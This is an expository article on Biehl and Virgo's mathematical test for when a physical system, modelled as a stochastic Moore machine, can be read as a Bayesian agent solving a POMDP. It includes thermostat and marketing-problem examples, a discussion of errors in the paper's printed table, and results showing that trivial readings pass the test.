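# Biehl and Virgo's criterion for interpreting physical systems as solving POMDPs

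## The question and the concepts it needs

Biehl and Virgo's criterion is a mathematical test of when an observer can justifiably describe a physical system as an agent, meaning something that has beliefs and a goal and acts on them. People describe each other, animals, chess programs and (half seriously) thermostats this way, and it isn't obvious which of these descriptions the physical facts support. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) consider the description justified if the system meets two conditions. First, each of its internal states can be assigned a belief so that the beliefs change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive. Second, its outputs are the best actions, given those beliefs, in some decision problem under uncertainty. The decision problem is part of the observer's interpretation, so neither its world nor its reward has to exist physically.

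### Dennett's stances, and a different question

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the predictor works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. A chemist does this in the laboratory, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot on a hot burner. From the intentional stance, the predictor ignores the physics and treats the thing as a rational agent: work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. Someone who expects a chess program to leave a knight alone, because taking it would cost the program a rook, is using the intentional stance. (There is also a design stance, from which people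 predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time without caring whether a spring or a battery drives it. Biehl and Virgo leave it aside.)

For Dennett, to be a believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. He saw that this definition might count too many things as believers. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

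He also discussed an objection from Robert Nozick. Martians who knew enough physics could predict humans particle by particle, without needing the intentional stance, so from their point of view humans might not be believers. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Indefinitely many movements of fingers and vocal cords all amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and a particle-by-particle prediction does not reveal what they have in common.

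Biehl and Virgo start from roughly the Martians' position. They assume that the observer already knows the system's physical dynamics, which they admit is a strong assumption. Such an observer has little left to gain in prediction, so Biehl and Virgo ask whether the dynamics are *consistent* with a reading of the system as a rational agent. A consistent reading attaches meanings to the physical states so that the changes of state look like revisions of belief and the outputs look like decisions. Whether a given reading of a given system is consistent has a definite mathematical answer. The question also concerns the inside of the system, whereas Dennett's test concerns how well one can predict behaviour. As a result, Dennett's reason for dismissing the lectern no longer applies, and some quite uninformative readings count as consistent.

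This work belongs to a wider research programme, which McGregor, timorl and Virgo later described in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). They call its subject "as-if" agency, or what it means to treat a system as though it were an agent, and they take no position on whether a "true" agent must meet some further condition. On this approach, a thermostat is worth studying even if sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

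### Machines and beliefs

Biehl and Virgo represent the physical system as a stochastic Moore machine, which has a set M of internal states, a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs. At each step, a machine in state m gives the output ω(m), then receives an input i and moves to a new state m′ with probability μ(m′ | i, m). The output function ω, which the paper calls the "expose function", is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so an input can affect the output only through the state it leads to. For example, a crude thermostat can be represented with two states, "heating" and "idle", which switch the boiler on and off, and two inputs, "cold" and "warm".

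The set of states can be far larger, even infinite. Biehl and Virgo chose this format because it covers the digital computers that control most artificial agents, though they say it is far from the most general one. The format also presupposes a boundary between the system and its surroundings, which may be hard to identify when the system is alive.

A belief, in this theory, is a probability distribution b over a set H of hidden states, where b(h) is the probability that the world is in state h. Bayes' rule updates a belief on new evidence by multiplying the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a mechanic gives an engine a 20% chance of being worn, and worn engines knock on 80% of test runs while healthy ones knock on 10%. If the engine knocks, the products are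 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for "worn" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "healthy", so the mechanic should now put the chance of wear at 0.16/0.24, or two thirds.

### Decisions under uncertainty

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds actions and rewards to this picture. Besides the hidden states H, it has a set A of actions, a set S of observations, a model kernel κ and a reward function r. If the world is in state h and the agent takes action a, κ(h′, s | h, a) is the probability that the next hidden state will be h′ and the agent will observe s. The reward r(h, a) is a number that measures how good it is to take action a in state h.

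The mechanic's problem becomes a POMDP if the mechanic chooses each week between running the engine and overhauling it, while the engine continues to wear unseen and the takings and repair bills determine the reward. The agent aims to maximize the expected total of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

On the face of it, the right action could depend on everything that the agent has ever seen and done. In fact the current belief is enough. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this result to Karl Johan Åström's work of 1965: in a standard POMDP the belief preserves everything in the past that matters for control. Two mechanics who share a model and have reached the same belief by different routes face the same problem from then on. After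 action a and observation s, the new belief b′ is

b′(h′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h) / Pr(s | b, a)

The denominator is the numerator summed over every h′, so it is the probability of observing s under the old belief. The formula is undefined when this probability is zero, which will matter for the test.

Since the agent knows its own belief, it can now treat the belief itself as the state of the problem, and nothing relevant is hidden any more. Each belief b has a value V*(b), the highest expected discounted reward that any way of acting can secure from there. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

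V*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) r(h, a) + γ Σₛ Pr(s | b, a) V*(b′) ]

The sum over h is the immediate reward that the agent expects from action a. The sum over s is the average value of the beliefs that may follow, where the update formula gives b′ for each possible observation. V* appears on both sides, so the equation relates the value of each belief to the values of its possible successors, and solving it means finding a function that satisfies it for every belief. The optimal policy π* then picks, for each belief, an action that reaches the maximum. Such an action can bring little immediate reward. Stripping down the engine to inspect it earns nothing that week, but it may still be the best choice, because a mechanic who knows the engine's condition makes better decisions afterwards.

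Biehl and Virgo point out that a solved POMDP is itself a stochastic Moore machine. Its internal state is the belief b, its input is the observation, and its output is π*(b). Interpreting this machine as a rational agent is straightforward because its states are already beliefs. A physical device has states such as voltages or gear positions, so anyone interpreting it this way has to specify which belief each state stands for.

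### A reasoner without a goal

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) had supplied the tool for that in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, which covers beliefs but not goals or actions. They start from a machine that takes inputs and changes state, and they ignore any outputs. The observer supplies a model κ of how a hidden state changes and produces the inputs, and an interpretation map ψ that assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input can take the machine from m to m′, the belief ψ(m′) is the one Bayes' rule yields from ψ(m) and that input. Inputs to which the model gives probability zero are exempt. They call a machine together with a consistent interpretation a *reasoner*.

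One of Biehl and Virgo's examples is a very simple machine with memory. Its state is a whole number k, its inputs are +1 and −1, and it adds each input to k. It therefore stores how many more +1s than −1s it has received, but not the total number of inputs or their order.

For the interpretation, imagine two biased coins. Coin A comes up +1 three times in four, and coin B comes up −1 three times in four. One of them, nobody knows which, is producing all the inputs. Every +1 then multiplies the odds in favour of coin A by three, and every −1 divides them by three. If the odds are even at k = 0, they are 3ᵏ to 1 at count k, so

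ψ(coin A | k) = 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ)

This is 1/2 at k = 0, 3/4 at k = 1 and 9/10 at k = 2. To check one step, suppose the machine is at k = 2 when a −1 arrives. Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for coin A and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for coin B, so the new probability of coin A is 3/4. The −1 also moves the machine to k = 1, where ψ assigns the same belief, 3/4. The same check works at every count. The machine doesn't need to store the totals, because 101 +1s and 99 −1s are just as good evidence for coin A as two +1s.

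The machine only adds and subtracts. The observer supplies the coins and probabilities, but the machine's behavior limits which interpretations are valid. If the machine ignored every −1, this interpretation would fail, because the belief in coin A should decrease after a −1 but the state would not change.

The interpretation also does not have to be true of the world. Suppose a clockwork device feeds the machine +1 and −1 alternately forever. The count then alternates between 0 and 1, and the attributed belief between 1/2 and 3/4. The updating is correct Bayesian reasoning about a coin, even though there is no coin. Virgo and colleagues intended this result. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine's own dynamics, so that a system can count as a reasoner even if it is wrong about its surroundings.

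The same machine can also have several consistent interpretations. Virgo and colleagues describe a second counter, which keeps separate totals of the +1s and the −1s. One can read it as estimating the unknown bias of a single coin, anywhere between 0 and 1. But the two totals also determine their difference, so the two-coin reading fits too, and nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either reading. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether wider facts, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for, could decide between them.

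### What the 2022 paper adds

Biehl and Virgo extend the idea of a reasoner to something that acts. They let the model kernel depend on an action, so that the interpretation can include the machine's influence on the hidden state. A POMDP's reward function supplies the goal. The machine counts as rational under this interpretation if, in every internal state m, its output ω(m) equals π*(ψ(m)), the optimal action for the belief that m stands for. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the pair of machine and POMDP an agent, not the machine alone. The machine does not observe the rewards, and its actions have to be optimal only in the attributed model, so it can meet the criterion and still do badly in its actual environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same programme, moves away from internal states and deals only with interpretations of outward behaviour.

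Biehl, of the Tokyo research company Cross Labs, and Virgo, of the Earth-Life Science Institute in the same city, released the paper as a preprint in September 2022 and revised it in July 2025. They also published it in the proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Active Inference, which met in Grenoble on 19 September 2022. The paper suited the workshop because active inference is a body of theory in which a system's internal states encode probabilistic beliefs about the world outside it.

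Biehl and Virgo present their definition as an example of the kind of answer they are looking for, and say that the general question is far from settled. They chose Moore machines, exact Bayesian updating and POMDPs for precision, and do not suggest that these choices are realistic for living organisms. They suspect that other choices would lead to other notions of an agent, and they do not argue that all agents are rational or even that all agents have beliefs and goals. In the abstract for his seminar *Interpreting systems as agents* (2023) at the Basque Center for Applied Mathematics, Biehl called the result a "formal sufficient condition", so a system that fails the test may still be an agent in some other sense.

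## The test and two worked examples

To apply the test, an observer needs a full description of the machine and a proposed interpretation, which consists of a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ. The POMDP's actions must be the machine's outputs, and its observations must be the machine's inputs. The observer chooses the hidden states, the model kernel κ and the reward function r. Biehl and Virgo then impose two equations, a belief condition and an action condition, that must hold in every internal state, even one the machine never reaches.

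### The belief condition

Suppose the machine is in state m. It gives the output ω(m), receives an input i and moves to m′. Under the interpretation, an agent with belief ψ(m) has taken the action ω(m) and observed i, so Bayes' rule determines what it should believe next. The belief condition requires ψ(m′) to be exactly that belief:

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) / Pr(i | m)

The term ψ(h | m) is the probability of hidden state h under the belief ψ(m). As in the POMDP's update formula, the denominator is the numerator summed over every h′. Here that sum is Pr(i | m), the model's probability of input i given machine state m. The equation must hold for every h′, every input i with Pr(i | m) > 0, and every m′ that the machine can reach from m on that input.

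Biehl and Virgo remove the fraction from the equation by multiplying both sides by Pr(i | m) and by μ(m′ | i, m), which avoids division by zero and builds in the exemptions. If the machine cannot go from m to m′ on input i, then μ(m′ | i, m) is zero, so both sides are zero and ψ(m′) can be anything. The same happens if the input is *subjectively impossible*, meaning that the attributed model gives it probability zero in the current state. The machine may then move to any state. Biehl and Virgo think this is reasonable, since one can't expect an interpretation to cover events it rules out.

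A machine that moves at random may have several possible next states after the same input. Bayes' rule yields only one new belief, so ψ has to assign that belief to all of them. The randomness can therefore affect which of these synonymous states the machine enters, but not the attributed belief.

The paper's Definition 3, which contains this condition, is more liberal because the observer can choose a separate function from the machine's states to actions, and these actions don't have to match the machine's outputs. Even a machine without outputs can satisfy the definition under an interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world. Biehl and Virgo remark that such "actions" exist only in the interpretation. If there is only one possible action, the definition reduces to the earlier one for reasoners.

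### The action condition

Definition 5 takes that freedom away. The attributed actions must now be the machine's real outputs, and each output must be the best one available:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

To check this, the observer takes a state m, looks up its belief ψ(m), solves the POMDP for the best action under that belief, and compares that action with what the machine does. Because the policy π* gives one action for each belief, two states with the same belief must produce the same output, even where the POMDP has two equally good actions.

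Neither equation has a term for the machine's actual surroundings. The reward function enters only through π*, which the observer calculates, so no part of the machine has to represent a reward.

### Why the two conditions fit together

The optimal policy comes from the Bellman equation, which assumes that beliefs change by the POMDP's own update formula, but the belief condition is about the machine's states and the outputs it actually gives. If the machine's belief updates differed from that formula, it could give the best output for its present belief, then move to a wrong belief and fail to solve the POMDP over time.

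Proposition 1 in the paper rules this out. It applies to any machine with a consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP. When such a machine receives an input that has positive probability under that interpretation, the belief attached to any next state it can reach is the one the POMDP's update formula gives for the old belief, the optimal action and that input.

To prove this, we divide the undivided equation by μ(m′ | i, m), which is above zero because the machine can reach m′, and by Pr(i | m), which is above zero because the input is possible under the model. This leaves the fraction above, with ω(m) as the action. By the action condition, ω(m) equals π*(ψ(m)), and substituting this into the fraction gives exactly the POMDP's update formula.

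It follows that V*(ψ(m)) can serve as the value of the machine state m, and that ω is an optimal policy on the machine's own states. Within the POMDP, a device that has only voltages or gear positions performs as well as one that stores the probabilities explicitly. The exemption for impossible inputs does not affect performance there because such inputs never arrive, although they might in the machine's real surroundings.

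### A thermostat that passes

A thermostat is small enough to check by hand. It has two states, "cold" and "hot", and moves to whichever one matches the sensor reading. It outputs "on" in the cold state and "off" in the hot state.

The POMDP in the interpretation is a room with two hidden states, also called cold and hot. If the room is cold, "on" makes it hot with probability 0.9, and "off" leaves it cold. If the room is hot, "off" keeps it hot with probability 0.9, and "on" always keeps it hot. The sensor shows the new temperature exactly. The reward for each step is 1 if the room is hot at the start and 0 otherwise, minus 0.5 if the action is "on". The discount factor is 0.9. The map ψ assigns the system's state cold the belief that the room is certainly cold, and its state hot the belief that the room is certainly hot.

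The thermostat satisfies the belief condition. In state cold the output is "on", so under the model the reading is "hot" with probability 0.9 and "cold" with probability 0.1. In state hot the output is "off", and the probabilities happen to be the same. Both readings are therefore possible in both states. Either reading makes it certain whether the room is hot or cold, and the thermostat moves to the state that represents that certainty.

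For the action condition, start with the value of doing what the thermostat does:

V(hot) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(hot) + 0.1 V(cold)]

V(cold) = −0.5 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(hot) + 0.1 V(cold)]

The brackets are identical, so the two values differ by 1.5. Solving the equations gives 8.65 for hot and 7.15 for cold. Choosing "on" once in a hot room and then returning to the thermostat's rule is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.65 = 8.285, which is less than 8.65. Choosing "off" once in a cold room and then returning to the rule is worth 0.9 × 7.15 = 6.435, which is less than 7.15. Neither change helps, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation and the thermostat's rule is optimal. Only two beliefs need checking, because an agent with an exact sensor is always certain whether the room is hot or cold.

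The result depends on the price of heating, though not very delicately. Leaving the heating on in a hot room costs 0.5 now and removes a one-in-ten risk of a cold room, which is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.135. If heating were nearly free, the insurance would be worth buying and the thermostat would fail the test. If it were ruinously expensive, sitting in the cold would be better. By the same arithmetic, any price from about 0.10 to 4.26 makes the thermostat's outputs optimal, and nothing inside the device picks out one price from that range. (It also passes under a reading that gives it the opposite goal.)

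Suppose next that someone disconnects the boiler. The room stays cold, the sensor reads "cold" at every step, and the thermostat outputs "on" forever. The thermostat still passes the test, because the attributed model gives each of these readings a probability of 0.1, not zero, and the right response to a "cold" reading is still certainty that the room is cold. The model describes this room badly, but the test does not involve comparing the model with the room.

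A more sensible agent would begin to suspect that the boiler is broken, but the belief condition prevents an observer from attributing this suspicion to the thermostat. Suppose the observer adds a permanently broken boiler to the hidden states and lets ψ give it a probability of 10% in state cold. A "cold" reading after "on" is certain if the boiler is broken and has probability 0.1 if it works, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of a broken boiler to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. But the thermostat has only two states and stays in cold, to which ψ can assign only one belief. Any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same contradiction.

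### The paper's example

Biehl and Virgo's own example has a continuum of states. They built it from a problem in Sondik (1978), *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, to prove that machines with such interpretations exist. *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hansen, 1997) explains the scenario behind the problem. A company cannot see whether consumers prefer its brand (hidden state 1) or not (hidden state 2). It can market a luxury version of its product (action 1) or a standard version (action 2), and it observes whether people buy (observation 1) or don't (observation 2).

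The machine's state m is a number from 0 to 1, which ψ reads as the probability of hidden state 1. The output is 1 if m is below 0.1188, and 2 otherwise. Biehl and Virgo print the following figures for the POMDP:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving to hidden state 1, from state 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability of moving to hidden state 1, from state 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of input 1 if the new hidden state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
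| Probability of input 1 if the new hidden state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward in hidden state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward in hidden state 2 | −4 | −3 |

When m = 0.5, the output is 2, and the next hidden state is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. If input 1 arrives, the weights in Bayes' rule are 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for hidden state 1 and 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 for hidden state 2, so the posterior probability of hidden state 1 is 0.405/0.625 = 0.648. If input 2 arrives, the weights are 0.045 and 0.33, and the posterior probability is 0.12. The machine's update rule gives the same two probabilities.

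Bayes' rule and the printed rule agree everywhere else too. For input 1 and any m of at least 0.1188, for instance, Bayes' rule gives (0.36 + 0.09m) / (0.6 + 0.05m), which equals the printed rule, 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60). The belief condition therefore holds for Biehl and Virgo's table, as they say when they describe it as "tedious to check but true".

### An error in the printed numbers

Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's solution for the action condition, but the condition fails with the printed figures. The failure shows at m = 1, where the agent is sure that the hidden state is 1. Output 1 earns 4 in that state and output 2 earns nothing, yet the machine gives output 2.

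An immediate gain could in principle cost more later, so the comparison has to include the future. The paper prints no discount factor, but Hansen uses 0.9 for this problem. The calculation is manageable because m always lies in one of three ranges (below 0.1188, from there to about 0.472, and above that), and the current range and the input fix the next range. One can therefore find the value of the machine's behaviour from six linear equations, one for each pair of range and hidden state. The solutions, rounded to two decimals, are:

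| Range of m | Value in hidden state 1 | Value in hidden state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (output 1) | −12.01 | −19.10 |
| Middle (output 2) | −15.13 | −18.49 |
| High (output 2) | −15.10 | −18.40 |

At m = 1 the machine's behaviour is therefore worth about −15.1. If it gave output 1 just once, m would fall to 0.077 after input 1 (the low range) or to 0.333 after input 2 (the middle range). The total would be

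4 + 0.9 × [0.2 × (0.2 × −12.01 + 0.8 × −15.13) + 0.8 × (0.6 × −19.10 + 0.4 × −18.49)]

or about −12.2. One change of output gains nearly 3 points, so the machine does not solve the POMDP in the table.

The most likely explanation is, in part, that the last two rows of the POMDP table are costs rather than rewards. Sondik's abstract describes a "discounted cost" problem, in which an agent tries to keep costs low. If the rows are costs, output 2 is the better choice at m = 1, as it should be, but the machine still gives the wrong output in some states. With the other figures unchanged, the best policy switches from output 1 to output 2 at about m = 0.164, while the machine switches at 0.1188, so its output is wrong between those values. For example, the machine enters m = 0.12 from 0.5 after input 2, and gives output 2 there. With the best decisions afterwards, output 2 has an expected total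 cost of −18.35 in that state, while output 1 has a lower one of −18.51 (a negative cost is a gain).

Hansen's version of the problem removes most of the remaining discrepancy. For action 1, he gives 0.8 instead of 0.2 for both the probability that hidden state 1 persists and the probability of observation 1 in that state. With these two changes and the entries read as costs, the switch occurs at about 0.119, which matches 0.1188 to three decimal places.

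Hansen's statement that marketing the luxury version increases brand preference supports his first figure, 0.8. With that figure, a consumer who already prefers the brand is more likely to keep preferring it under luxury marketing than under standard marketing (0.5). With 0.2, luxury marketing would make the consumer less likely to keep preferring it.

But he does label the disputed entries "expected reward", and it makes commercial sense for a luxury product to earn 4 when people like the brand and lose 4 when they don't. His solution fits better if the entries are costs. At one point in the solution where the company markets the standard product, he gives a value of 14.82 if consumers prefer the brand and 18.20 if they don't. If the entries were rewards, the situation without brand preference would be the worse one, because all its entries are negative. Readers can compare the figures with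 another copy of Sondik's examples, which can be downloaded from the online collection *POMDP Example Domains*.

Correcting the table alone would break the belief condition, because the printed update rule for m below 0.1188 uses the two disputed figures. With Hansen's numbers, the rule for m in that range should give a new m of (20 + 12m)/(35 + 3m) after input 1 and (5 + 3m)/(15 − 3m) after input 2. The threshold would also need more precision than four decimal places, because the action condition applies to every m between 0 and 1, and states between the rounded and exact thresholds would have the wrong output.

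### Why the definition survives

The mistake affects the example and not the definition or Proposition 1, neither of which depends on Sondik's numbers. Nor does it put the existence of such machines in doubt. Any POMDP with an optimal policy still yields the machine whose states are the beliefs themselves. The interpretation map sends each state to itself, so the belief condition holds because of how the machine updates, and the action condition because of how it chooses its outputs. (For observations of probability zero, Biehl and Virgo suggest simply leaving the belief as it is.)

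The states don't have to be beliefs either. The counter from the two-coin example, which stores only a whole number k, is another example once it has outputs. Suppose it outputs "A" when k is zero or more and "B" otherwise, and the attributed reward is 1 for naming the coin that produces the inputs and 0 for naming the other. The outputs don't affect the coins or later inputs, so the best action is always to name the more probable coin, which is A when k is positive and B when k is negative. When k is zero, the two actions are equally good.

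## What the test admits and excludes

### A thermostat that wants the cold

The thermostat also passes the test under a reading in which its goal is a cold room. Swapping "hot" with "cold" and "on" with "off" throughout the POMDP produces this reading. In the new model, "off" turns a hot room cold with probability 0.9, and "on" leaves it hot. A cold room stays cold with certainty under "off" and with probability 0.9 under "on". The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in a cold room and loses 0.5 each time it chooses "off". The interpretation map does not change, so the state hot still stands for certainty that the room is hot.

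The old optimal policy was "on" in a cold room and "off" in a hot one. The swap turns each of these rules into the other, so the policy stays the same and doesn't need recalculating. An observer can therefore describe the device as liking warmth and accepting a penalty to heat the room, or as liking cold and accepting a penalty to cool it. Under the second description, the thermostat believes that the boiler warms nothing and that a cold room warms up by itself one time in ten unless something cools it.

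Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes which policy is best. The classical theorems of decision theory derive a utility scale from an agent's preferences, and they leave open only fairly simple changes to that scale. McGregor and colleagues point out that interpretations of a system's behaviour can differ much more radically. The two readings of the thermostat differ in this way.

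Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the pair of machine and POMDP, so the two readings describe two agents that share a device, and the theory does not assign the device a goal of its own. McGregor and colleagues even consider it a strength that a device can have more than one reading, because if taking the intentional stance is optional, there can also be different ways to take it. This position is coherent, but it means that passing the test cannot show what a system wants.

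An observer who needs a single interpretation has to look outside the device. Virgo and colleagues suggested that the designer's intentions or the system's evolutionary history might determine which one to choose. Another possibility, which Biehl and Virgo mention as an interesting special case, is to require the model kernel to match the real surroundings. This would rule out the second reading, because real boilers warm rooms. But it would also rule out every agent with mistaken beliefs, including the thermostat whose boiler someone has disconnected. It would not fix the reward either, since the penalty attributed to heating could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

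### A reading for every deterministic machine

Some readings are not so much perverse as empty. Take any deterministic machine with n possible inputs, and let the hidden world be a copy of the machine itself. The hidden states are the machine's states, and ψ(m) is certainty that the hidden state is m. The rest of the POMDP is as follows:

κ(h′, i | h, a) = 1/n if input i takes the machine from h to h′, and 0 otherwise

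r(h, a) = 1 if a = ω(h), and 0 otherwise

The belief condition holds because an agent that is certain of m and observes i should become certain of the state that follows m on input i. The machine moves to that state, and ψ maps that state to certainty about it. The action condition holds because actions have no effect on the hidden world, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, which is ω(m). Every deterministic machine with finitely many inputs therefore passes the test. Under this interpretation, the machine's goal is to output whatever it does output, much as the goal attributed to the lectern in Dennett's example is to stay where it is.

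This agent's actions change nothing and its reward depends directly on the outputs, but the machine still passes if both features are removed. The modified hidden world has an extra state, "doom", from which there is no escape. The world behaves as before while the agent's action is ω(h), but moves to doom after any other action. The reward is 0 in doom and 1 in every other hidden state, so it depends only on the state of the world, and the agent's actions matter a great deal.

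McGregor and colleagues obtained a similar result for outward behaviour. In place of a POMDP they use a *teleo-environment*, which receives the system's outputs, supplies its inputs and sometimes emits a success signal that the system cannot observe. The goal attributed to the system is to maximise the probability of at least one success. They show that every system has such an interpretation, though a "possibly trivial" one. They also show that a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour in some teleo-environment if and only if the system is deterministic.

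The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* also uses a doom environment, where success never occurs. For a given deterministic system, the proof constructs an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at each step as long as the behaviour matches that system's, and turns into doom after the first deviation. The system itself is certain to succeed eventually, while any other behaviour might deviate before the first success and so does worse. Random behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well, so random behaviour is never uniquely optimal. It can still tie for optimal, as it does in the doom environment, where every behaviour fails.

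McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". An observer can't distinguish agents from other systems by checking whether their behavior is optimal for *some* goal. The copy construction shows that looking inside a deterministic machine doesn't help either.

Making the test more informative requires restricting the POMDPs that an observer may use. Requiring the agent to be uncertain about something isn't enough, because the observer can add an irrelevant coin to the hidden world and have it flipped, unseen, at every step. A more promising rule is that the POMDP must have fewer hidden states than the machine has states. This rule excludes the copy but still admits the counter from the two-coin example, because the counter's infinitely many states represent beliefs about only two possibilities. It also excludes the thermostat, which needs two different beliefs and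 so at least two hidden states. But a machine with duplicate states could still pass, because the observer could copy a version of it without the duplicates.

The safest restriction is to fix the POMDP, or a short list of candidates, before examining the machine. For example, a thermostat with its outputs reversed fails the test if the original room POMDP is fixed in advance. With this restriction, the observer needs a hypothesis about the goal from some other source, and the test only checks it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank the permissible interpretations. They suspect that the way to rank them involves bounded rationality, meaning rational choice with limited memory or computing power.

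### Machines that move at random

Only a machine that involves chance can fail the test under every reading. One example has a single input, the tick of a clock, and two states, A and B. It outputs the name of its current state, and at each tick it moves to A or B with equal probability. The tick is the only input, so the model must give it a probability of one. From A, the same tick can lead to A or B, so the belief condition makes ψ(A) and ψ(B) equal. The optimal policy then prescribes the same output in both states, but the machine's outputs differ, so it fails for any choice of hidden states, model kernel and reward.

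The random machine's failure depends on π* picking only one action when several are equally good. If any of the tied actions were acceptable, the machine would pass under a POMDP with one hidden state and a constant reward, because only one belief is possible and all actions are equally good. Every other stochastic Moore machine would pass for the same reason, so the test would exclude no machine in this class.

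Virgo and colleagues had already found a more general obstacle. Suppose a finite machine can move from any state to any state on any input. In each state, the model must give at least one input a positive probability. That input can take the machine to every state, so the interpretation must assign the same belief to every state. They conclude that non-trivial interpretations of a finite machine require some of its transitions to be impossible, however probable the others are.

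This makes the test very sensitive to noise. If thermal noise gives the thermostat one chance in a trillion of jumping to the wrong state at any step, both of its states must carry the same belief, and the thermostat fails the test. This is awkward for a theory of physical systems, because real devices are never perfectly reliable. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate Bayesian updating, which would be the natural remedy, but Biehl and Virgo use only exact updating.

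A simpler option is for the observer to move the boundary of the system and count the source of the noise as part of the surroundings. The random jumps then become responses to an additional input, and the machine is deterministic. The A/B machine passes in this form too, with a copy of itself as the hidden world. Whether a random system passes can thus depend on where the observer draws its boundary.

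The observer also has more interpretations to choose from because the test doesn't constrain how a machine responds to subjectively impossible inputs. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine with three states and two inputs. Suppose a lamp is either permanently red or permanently green, and the inputs show its colour. The first state stands for even odds, the second for certainty that the lamp is red, and the third for certainty that it is green. From the first state, the input "red" moves the machine to the second state and "green" moves it to the third. Repeating the same input then changes nothing. But if "green" arrives when the machine is in the second state, it moves at random. The interpretation is still consistent, because "green" is subjectively impossible in that state. Virgo and colleagues compare this freedom to logic, where any proposition follows from a contradiction.

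An observer can exploit the exemption to make a machine pass even if it responds at random to almost every input. For example, a machine with a hundred possible inputs might change state predictably in response to one and at random in response to the other ninety-nine. If the predictable input always arrives under the attributed model, the copy construction works for that input and the exemption covers the rest.

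Virgo and colleagues mention several stricter alternatives: leaving the belief undefined after an impossible input, adding conditions that keep it meaningful, or permitting only models without impossible inputs. The last option would rule out the trick with the hundred inputs but not the original copy construction, which gives every input the same positive probability.

### Acting optimally without exact beliefs

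The test can also reject an interpretation that looks entirely sensible. Hansen found a controller with only three internal states that acts optimally in Sondik's marketing problem. Naming its states after the strength of the evidence for brand preference, we can write it out in full:

| State | Product marketed | Next state after a purchase | Next state after no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Standard | High | Middle |
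| Middle | Standard | High | Low |
| Low | Luxury | High | Middle |

If the controller starts in the high state, it markets the luxury version whenever the number of non-purchases since the last purchase is positive and even. This Moore machine solves the problem perfectly if it starts in the right state, but it fails Biehl and Virgo's test for this POMDP, as does every other machine with finitely many states.

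To see why, suppose a finite machine passes the test and receives one purchase after another. After the first purchase, its belief in brand preference is high enough to make the standard product the best choice. Each further purchase brings the belief closer to 0.6628, the value at which another purchase makes no difference. A finite machine must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and therefore to the same belief. A belief that keeps getting closer to 0.6628 never repeats, so the machine must have a state whose belief is exactly that value.

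Now let one consumer decline to buy. The belief falls to 0.1271, which is still just high enough for the standard product. A purchase then raises it to 0.6126, and further purchases raise it to 0.6583, 0.6624 and so on. It never reaches 0.6628, because the update always takes a belief below that value to another one below it. The machine would need a separate state for each of these infinitely many beliefs. The exemption for impossible inputs is no help, since both observations always have a positive probability here. (The argument uses only the figures for the standard product, on which Hansen and Biehl and Virgo agree.)

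The controller doesn't need such precision. *My Brain is Full* (2013) explains that each state in a controller of Hansen's type corresponds to an action and to a vector of the value function. In the marketing problem, the vector has two numbers, the expected total if consumers prefer the brand and the expected total if they don't. A single state can therefore be the best one for a range of beliefs. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* includes in its definition of a controller a function that selects the starting state from the initial belief. This function maps beliefs to states, so many beliefs can share a state, whereas Biehl and Virgo's ψ must assign each state a single belief.

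Hansen considers it an advantage that such a policy runs without tracking the belief. His method also found optimal controllers with only a few states for some other problems, although not every POMDP has an optimal controller with finitely many states.

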